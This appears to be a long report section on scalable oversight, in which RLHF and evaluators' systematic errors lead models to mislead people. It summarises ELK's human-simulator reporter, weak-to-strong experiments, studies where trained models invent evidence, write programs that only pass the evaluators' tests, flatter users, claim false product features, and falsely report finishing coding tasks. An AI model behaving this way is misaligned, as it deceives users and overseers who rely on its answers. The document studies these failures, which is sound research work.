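
Pretraining helps less when an evaluator has chosen a fluent answer that contained an invented reference. People write a great deal about both what is accurate and what impresses readers, so a pretrained model probably has both concepts, and it could take little information to specify either one. The pretraining text also doesn't identify a mistake that nearly all of its writers share.

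### Two reporters with the same training record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, describes how an AI system could learn the wrong concept from training. Its example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

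At least two reporters would perform perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every position, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

When a robber carries the diamond out in front of the camera, both reporters answer "no". They also agree when somebody tampers with the camera so clumsily that a person would notice. They disagree once the tampering is good enough to fool the evaluator. To predict footage of a diamond that is no longer there, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, so the translator answers "no" while the simulator answers "yes". If a case like this gets into the training data, the evaluator will label it "yes", and training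 will favour the simulator.

In the example of the reviewer with 100 programs, suppose a learner initially considers "has a security hole" 1,000 times as likely to be the intended concept as "has a hole that this reviewer would notice". If the learner treats her mistakes as random slips, each wrong label might have a probability of 0.04 under the first description. Under the second it might have a probability of 0.99, because she predictably misses holes in long files. Each mistake then shifts the odds towards the second description by a factor of about 25, and four mistakes shift them by about 375,000. That outweighs the initial odds, so the learner ends up predicting what the reviewer would notice. If her mistakes had been random, knowing her habits wouldn't have helped to predict them, and the second description would have gained almost nothing.

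Neural networks don't learn by exactly this calculation, but Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about any systematic error that the simulator can copy. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, the error rate would have to be well below one in 10,000, far lower than human judges achieved in the debate experiments. They suggest penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and using an AI critic to warn evaluators where they might be wrong. Evaluators can then decline to judge when they are unsure, as long as they remain confident about enough other cases.

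Even perfect labels wouldn't determine which of the two reporters training produces, so Christiano and colleagues considered whether training could favour the simpler one. The translator looks simpler because it only has to find each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people form beliefs. But that model stays the same size however sophisticated the predictor becomes. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, finding the diamond takes more work, and at some point translating becomes more complicated than simulating.

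Relying on speed has a similar drawback. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences, while the simulator has to compute from scratch what a person would think. This makes the translator faster if the training questions require difficult reasoning. If the questions are easy, the simulator needs only a fixed amount of computation, and the translator could take longer because it has to search trillions of variables in a huge predictor. Christiano and colleagues still consider speed more promising than simplicity, because well-chosen training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

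Language models may make the simulator more likely, because they have learned to predict what people write and so already contain much of what a simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter which shares parameters with the predictor may therefore lean towards imitating people. Pretraining is the source of both this worry and Barnett's optimism, since it makes human opinions as well as human values easy to specify.

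Better training data can expose some simulators. For example, a trusted person could secretly tamper with the camera, then label the footage herself. A reporter that copied an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. A reporter that reasoned as well as possible using human concepts would get them right, but would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. A later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose which story to report from those that fit the footage, so its answers vary without tracking what happened.

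These counterexamples describe what could happen without showing how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, but they also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would become a translator. Experiments are needed to find out whether it would.

### Weak models teaching strong ones

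In 2023, before anyone had a superhuman model to supervise, Burns and colleagues found a way to run such experiments by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. When the student did better than its supervisor, they called the result *weak-to-strong generalisation*. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could perform.

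Their measure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one test, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was 41.5%. A high PGR doesn't imply high accuracy. Another model trained on AlexNet's labels reached only 60.7% but had a PGR of about 58%, because it reached just 63.7% when trained on correct labels.

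The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three types of task:

| Task | What the student had to do | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Choose between two answers, for example about ethics or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
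| Reward modelling | Predict which ChatGPT response people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Two simple changes helped, though neither worked everywhere. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, training a chain of increasingly large students, each labelling examples for the next, worked better than training the largest student directly on the weak supervisor's labels.

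The weakest results came from the task most like RLHF, and even a PGR of 100% there wouldn't have shown that the student had learned what people want. The correct answers in that task were people's preferences between responses, mistakes included, so a student with that PGR would have become very good at predicting approval.

The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat its mistakes on at least 10% of examples. When the supervisor was much smaller, the student often improved early in training and then got worse. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

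Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold when the supervisor is human. Their students had learned to predict human text and had little practice predicting the output of small language models, so a superhuman model may copy its human supervisor much more easily than these students could copy theirs. Burns and colleagues add that the students had probably seen similar questions with human answers in pretraining, which makes the relevant knowledge easier to elicit than knowledge no person has.

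The artificial test with easily reproduced errors used science questions and came closer to testing the human simulator. The supervisor was a simple classifier using some of a language model's internal features, and the student used all of them. The student hardly improved on its supervisor, but when the same number of errors were random, it did much better than its labels. In another test, supervisors mislabelled the longest questions, and students learned this pattern much faster than a small model's ordinary mistakes. Confidence training could still help when errors were easy to copy.

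This supports the rival hypothesis in the conditions where it applies, but a classifier with more features is a poor proxy for a model that represents both what is true and what people would believe.

### Why students beat their supervisors

Later theory mostly attributes the successes to the student's failure to copy its supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that a student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit those mistakes, and that the gain tracks how much the two disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting quantities beats its supervisor by at least as much as they disagree. It also recommends against training the student for too long, because it may overfit the supervisor's labels.

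*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists existing explanations for why a student model can outperform its supervisor, including greater capacity in the student, stronger constraints on what it learns, and stopping before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. These explanations concern errors that the student can't copy or doesn't have time to copy. They offer little reassurance about a model that can predict its evaluators' mistakes. Such a model could match their labels perfectly, and there would then be no disagreement between them and no guaranteed gain.

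*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines the harder case of systematic errors. It analyses three methods, including brief training on weak labels, and proves that none has all the desired properties. Training on weak labels doesn't reliably approach the right answer, even with unlimited data. Mixing in data from another source generally doesn't help if that source is biased too. The analysis covers biases that a student can learn, so it is relevant to the rival hypothesis, but it doesn't establish how often pretrained language models would learn such biases.

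Students can also perform worse than their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that this often happened when the data differed from what the models had seen before. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors while it trains the student. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and did over 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data.

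The supervisors in this experiment were weak models labelling unfamiliar data, so their errors were probably systematic rather than random. But copying alone can't explain the results, because a perfect copy would have been exactly as accurate as its supervisor. RAVEN's success also depends on some supervisors being better than others.

### Training on easy cases

Developers could avoid evaluators' errors by training a model only on questions that people answer correctly, then relying on it to extend what it learns to harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*, and Christiano and colleagues proposed training their reporter this way.

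Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, using a website's difficulty ratings, which were based on how well people did on the puzzles. The training improved average performance across puzzles of all levels, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about the same as models without it, or slightly worse. Burns and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank questions from several language tasks by difficulty. In preliminary tests, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did very well on the harder questions, although errors in the ranking may have made the results look better than they were.

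All the training labels in these tests were correct, so the supervisor made no errors that a student could copy. The tests show how far a skill extends beyond its training examples, but not whether a model that could predict a mistaken evaluator would answer as she does.

Developers most need this approach for the tasks where it is hardest to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that do safety research for which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it instead to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent only learns to predict the results of flawed tests, and the developers can't judge its new experiments well enough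 to notice.

Some people expect that training on more and more tasks with checkable answers will eventually improve performance on uncheckable ones too. They can point to how well models already write, although nobody has a formal test for good prose. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so models probably learned it from direct feedback. They present an argument, not an experiment, and propose testing agents on research projects finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the researchers know the right answers but the agents don't. Without such tests, developers would need either a theory good enough to predict how training generalises or a better way to judge the hard task. A method such as debate might improve the judging, but then generalisation would no longer be an independent answer to human error.

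### Answers without labels

Because evaluators' labels can mislead a model, some researchers want to do without them. *Unsupervised elicitation* aims to draw out what a model knows by using properties that right answers should have, such as consistency. For example, if a model gives a 90% probability that a program is secure, it should give a 10% probability that it is insecure.

Some results in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggest that large models have knowledge to draw out. With only a handful of examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks as models trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also trained student models on a weak supervisor's labels, then used correct answers to fit a simple classifier to each student's internal activations. The classifiers were right 78% of the time on average. The same kind of classifier reached 72% on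 models without that training, and full training on correct answers reached 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the students' activations, even though the students' outputs partly followed the flaws. But the researchers needed correct answers to fit the classifiers that found them.

In the reward-modelling task, the researchers improved results somewhat without using correct answers. Before showing a student any preferences, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses, both good and bad, which raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The later labels still contained a small model's errors, but people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the text itself may have contained useful hints.

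None of these results shows that unsupervised methods would find the truth rather than human opinion. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for inconsistent answers about different situations, but found that a human simulator could learn to give consistent answers. People's mistaken beliefs can also be consistent to begin with. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. If a model answered every question about light as one of those physicists would have, it might pass most consistency tests, including those with questions about the aether.

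## Experiments on whether training exploits evaluators' errors

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and used their preferences to train simulated robots. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand from this project that only appeared to grasp a ball, a behavior that the evaluators' approval reinforced.

Such errors do the most harm when training selects for them, as in the example of choosing the best-looking of a thousand outputs. The seriousness of a case depends on whether evaluators shared the error, whether training made it more common, and whether a developer who knew about it could have used the same ratings to work out what the evaluators wanted.

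Evaluators probably shared the error about the robot hand, because the flat video made depth hard for anyone to judge. Training evidently made the false grasp more common, though OpenAI gives no figures. A developer who modelled the evaluators' beliefs, as Lang and Forré propose, could also have recovered the intended value from the ratings. OpenAI solved the problem more easily by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

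A second failure in the same project had a different cause. DeepMind (2017) reports that if people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model sometimes overestimated the value of situations nobody had rated. In one game, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win the point. No evaluator had made that mistake, so more feedback could have corrected it, whereas more feedback on the robot hand from the same camera angle would have made things worse.

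The method worked well when people could see what they were judging. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which an evaluator made in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Both tasks had known right answers. People without a time limit had agreed on the answers to the questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

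Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. A program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This was crude, but in a pilot study people had also relied on a few simple tests. The results of this automatic check correlated with people's verdicts on programs at 0.59, while different people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

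After the model was trained, 35 people judged answers to the questions. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
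|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF than before.

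Wen and colleagues read the outputs to see what RLHF had changed. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterwards the evidence was more plausible and the arguments were no longer self-contradictory. Before RLHF, faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. Afterwards, some passed all of the evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, whereas the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's tests immediately. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing.

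Most evaluators got worse, so the result isn't due to just a few gullible people. With only ten students, though, the increase for programs is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

A developer who knew the students' habits could infer part of what they wanted. Someone who approves a program after running four easy tests presumably wants it to work on harder inputs too. But the developer couldn't tell from the ratings which approved programs fail on those inputs, and would also need harder tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the full set of tests and the right answers, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less. Approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because that training didn't reward convincing explanations of right answers.

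### What the model could not read

The question-answering results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the model rarely had enough text to work out the right answer. During training, the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the remaining text insufficient to determine the answer in 86–88% of examples. The reward models weren't given any of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original training code, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

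They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and so did the reward. This is good evidence that approval and correctness can improve together when a model can find the right answer and its evaluator has the material to check it.

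It is less clear that the shortened passages caused the original result. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but hid the passages again. If missing text were the whole explanation, reward should have risen while accuracy fell, as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but that combination did not return. Chandna and colleagues also define the problem narrowly, as rising reward with falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues had mainly complained that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, and a run with rising reward and flat accuracy would fit that complaint.

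Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that companies without a leading laboratory's computing power may still have this problem. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, which is a fair description of some evaluators. But the original paper claimed to study "standard, innocuous practices", and according to the critics it didn't tell readers that the model was trained to answer questions about text it mostly couldn't see, or that the reward model wasn't given the passage.

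The critics did not repeat the part of the experiment with human evaluators, who had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF. Their three-minute limit may explain some of this, but the freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues had about 20 minutes per question and were still no more accurate than the model they were checking. The human results still show that a model can learn to fool people who have little time. The rerun suggests that training gives a model much less incentive to do this when it can earn the reward by answering correctly.

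The programming result is more credible, because passing even two simple tests is real evidence about a program. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics, who did not rerun this experiment, still write in their LessWrong post that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

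### Ratings that favour agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is a useful test because the bias is already in the ratings before training exploits it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic. Evaluators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, and training on a model of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

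Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such a bias worse. They assume that training raises the probability of high-reward answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the simplest case, every answer that endorses a user's false belief earns the same reward, and every answer that corrects it earns another. Their result then amounts to

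$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\,s\,\Delta}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the model endorses the belief before and after training, $\Delta$ is the extra reward for endorsing it, and $s$ is the strength of training. Suppose that endorsement earns one extra point. A model that endorses a false belief 30% of the time will do so 54% of the time after training with $s = 1$, and 76% with $s = 2$. If it starts at 1%, it reaches only 2.7% and 6.9%. A model that is confident of the facts is therefore much harder to corrupt, at least with moderate training.

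Real answers receive a range of rewards, and a few very attractive ones can reverse the effect of training. Suppose that every correction scores 1 point, while 99 in 100 endorsements score 0 and the other scores 6, perhaps because it is beautifully written. Corrections score higher on average, and weak training, with $s = 0.1$, lowers the rate of endorsement from 30% to 28%. But training with $s = 1$ raises it to 44%, because stronger training gives much more weight to the rare endorsement that scores 6. A developer who tested only $s = 0.1$ would wrongly conclude that training reduces sycophancy at higher strengths too.

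Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments across several models and datasets, some with biases they had added. They found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tested. They note that earlier evidence was mostly observational, so it often couldn't show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible.

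A developer who knows about this bias can correct it without new ratings. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level while changing the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible. The correction requires knowing which of the users' beliefs are false, since agreeing with a true belief is not a fault. This is easy for the date of a battle, but the developer may share the user's mistake about a disputed medical or political claim.

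### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

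Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on what users liked in the moment. If users enjoyed being flattered, a more flattering model would score well on both.

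The OpenAI case shows that a preference common enough to affect a trial can also affect a widely used model. It is weaker evidence about the cause than an experiment would be, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. The model also learned from users, who rate answers to their own questions and may enjoy hearing that they are right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, but they distinguish it from the usual RLHF, which relies on hired evaluators.

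Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably couldn't have shown what they wanted. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer might come from someone who wanted honest advice and mistook flattery for it, or from someone who simply wanted to be flattered. Knowing that users tend to like flattery doesn't show which. OpenAI used other means to decide how its models should respond, including its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave and discourages sycophancy. In doing so, it made a normative assumption about which of the users' reactions to respect. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and says that it will hold back a model over problems with its behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

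### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

People can also approve of advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see a table of three products' features and prices, while the customer, simulated by another language model, had to ask about them. The customer chose whether to buy and then judged the service.

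The researchers could calculate how well each purchase had really gone. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

With ordinary RLHF, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the assistant claimed that two did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest satisfaction rating. But in a shopping test, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used empty rhetoric,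 weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

Liang and colleagues then had the customer rate the service only after a language model had simulated what happened following the purchase. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and the true score, and the assistant now told the customer that no television on offer had 8K resolution. In an online study, people were also more satisfied and made better purchases with the assistant trained on the later ratings.

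This method works because the assistant's claims no longer affect what the customer learns about the product. The simulation can be wrong, but the assistant gains nothing by giving the customer false hopes. However, the method replaces the flawed ratings rather than showing how to recover the customer's wishes from them. It also depends on outcomes that appear soon or that a simulation can predict. A customer discovers the resolution of her television when she turns it on, but a company may not learn about a security hole for years. If the simulation missed the hole, evaluators wouldn't see it either.

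The experiment has some of the same weaknesses as the one on reading passages. The main models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and because a single model played all the customers during training, the experiment provides little evidence of how widely people share the error. But the assistant had all the information it needed to be truthful, and ordinary RLHF still taught it to mislead. The critics' explanation for the earlier experiment therefore doesn't apply, because it was that the model couldn't have known the right answer.

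### Experiments that need an answer key

All of these studies depended on researchers who knew more than the evaluators. OpenAI's researchers could tell that the robot hand wasn't holding anything, Wen and colleagues had the full set of tests, and Liang and colleagues had the product table. The results therefore exclude any errors that the researchers would also have missed.

It's hard to say which way this biases the findings. Researchers often choose conditions that make evaluators unusually easy to fool, such as a three-minute limit or a hidden product table, so the measured rates may be higher than in ordinary training. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. If they are right, errors that are easy to study could be a poor guide to the ones that matter most.

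Recent models still produce errors that people can catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The tests don't establish whether the models learned this behavior from evaluators' errors. Finding out would require training similar models, some on flawed ratings and others on accurate ones, and comparing the results, as Wen and colleagues did on a small scale.

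Testing a detection method on deliberately planted errors doesn't solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a method that checks a model's internal activations for signs of deception. It had identified faulty programs almost perfectly when other researchers trained a model to write them on purpose, but it did little better than guessing on programs that ordinary RLHF had made misleading.

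Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that only experts can judge. Non-experts would stand in for today's evaluators, and experts would supply the right answers. This would allow tests on harder material than television sets and short programs, with newer models and longer reviews. An output would still count as correct whenever the experts overlooked its flaw.

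## Detecting human error when nobody knows the right answer

In a *sandwiching* experiment, non-experts supervise an AI system with the help of an oversight method, and experts grade the non-experts' verdicts. It is called sandwiching because the system's ability lies between those of the two groups. Bowman and colleagues used this design in their 2022 experiment.

Flaws that experts overlook can distort the results considerably. Suppose non-experts review a set of programs containing 200 security holes and catch 120 of them. The experts find those 120 and another 40. The researchers will conclude that the non-experts missed 40 holes out of 160, or 25%, when they missed 80 out of 200, or 40%. A method that brought the non-experts up to the experts' level would get a perfect score and still miss 40 holes.

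Developers also need to know whether the method will work on outputs that no expert can judge. Researchers could test part of this by trying the same method with supervisors of different skill, for example first-year students, final-year students and professional programmers, and checking whether the share of errors caught falls as the supervisors get weaker. If the share stayed level over a wide range of skill, that would be a reason to trust the method on outputs slightly beyond what experts can judge. But some errors may occur only in outputs too complicated for experts to follow, and these experiments would not include them.

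### Spending more on the same question

People can also compare a quick judgement with a careful one. Wei Dai and Irving discussed this in connection with Irving's debate protocol, which assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but Wei Dai didn't see how an experiment could verify this one, because many of the questions have no known true answers to compare with people's.

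Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a larger and more expert team with more time. Designers who can do this, and who know how often each question comes up, can learn something about ε. Suppose engineers answer 200 questions in ten minutes each, and a team that takes a day on each question overturns three of their answers. If the team is right all three times, the engineers' error rate is at least 1.5%. But the protocol needs an upper limit on the error rate, and this comparison gives only a lower limit because it misses any mistakes the team shares with the engineers.

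Ecologists have a method for estimating what nobody has counted, which also works for errors under the right conditions. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team of reviewers finds $n_1$ security holes, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ holes are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team lists 30 holes, the other lists 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The teams have found 36 different holes between them, so about four remain. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hole is equally easy to find. If the program also contains 50 holes of a kind that neither team knows how to look for, neither list will change and the estimate will still be 40.

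Irving also suggested that designers raise ε until the method stops making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", but he expects designers to set a number of safety parameters this way when extra safety makes a system less useful.

Suppose debates about the payment program stay useful until the critic can overwrite 20 answers in 1,000. Designers would then set ε just below 2%, which gives the most protection possible while keeping the debates useful. This is enough if engineers are wrong on 1% of the questions but too little if they are wrong on 5%. Tuning would produce the same ε in both cases, so it doesn't show designers whether they have enough protection. They also have to recognise when the method has stopped making progress, which is hard to judge in safety research.

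### Errors in an expert answer key

Experts can often be wrong even when questions have definite answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and began a human review.

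According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems in the June 2026 version, correcting 135 and removing 12. The hardest tier had a similar error rate, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed.

The errors had survived expert vetting, but an AI-assisted review pointed to many of them, and people could then confirm and repair them. Checking a suspected error is often much easier than noticing it, so AI assistance can help people detect more errors. But an error that the author, the human reviewers and the AI system all share stays in the set, because none of them notices it.

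The FrontierMath errors are also a reason to trust sandwiching less. If the experts' answer to a question is wrong, a non-expert who answers correctly is marked wrong, and an oversight method that helps people do better than the experts looks like a failure. Automatic software checks can't solve this problem either, because some accept fixes that are known to be wrong.

### What a proof checker certifies

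Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer then checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. This check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument, and it is as reliable for a long proof as for a short one.

For some questions, people can use formal proofs to detect errors beyond their own competence. Quartz (2026) reports that in August OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript, with Lean proofs, solving ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least ten years. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step, but these proofs had no such gaps. Readers who couldn't follow the manuscript could therefore be confident that the formal statements were true.

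However, a proof checker certifies only the statement somebody wrote down, which may not be the one people meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. An author who forgets this can prove something that reads like a familiar claim but means something else.

The problem is greater outside pure mathematics. Suppose a company wants to prove that its payment program never leaks card numbers, and an engineer formalises this as "no outgoing message contains a complete card number". A program that leaks each number in two halves would satisfy this statement, and the proof would be valid. Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, but people still have to judge whether the statement covers everything they care about. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that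 formal verification still leaves mathematicians to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

Writing a result in Lean also takes effort, so many results have no formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the company's repository, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could be wrong.

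OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the issues, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

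These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That figure covers only the faults found in the first days, when few people had read much of the material, so it doesn't estimate how many manuscripts are wrong. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

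Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Selecting results for significance can favour errors, because a false proof can appear to establish a stronger result than a true one.

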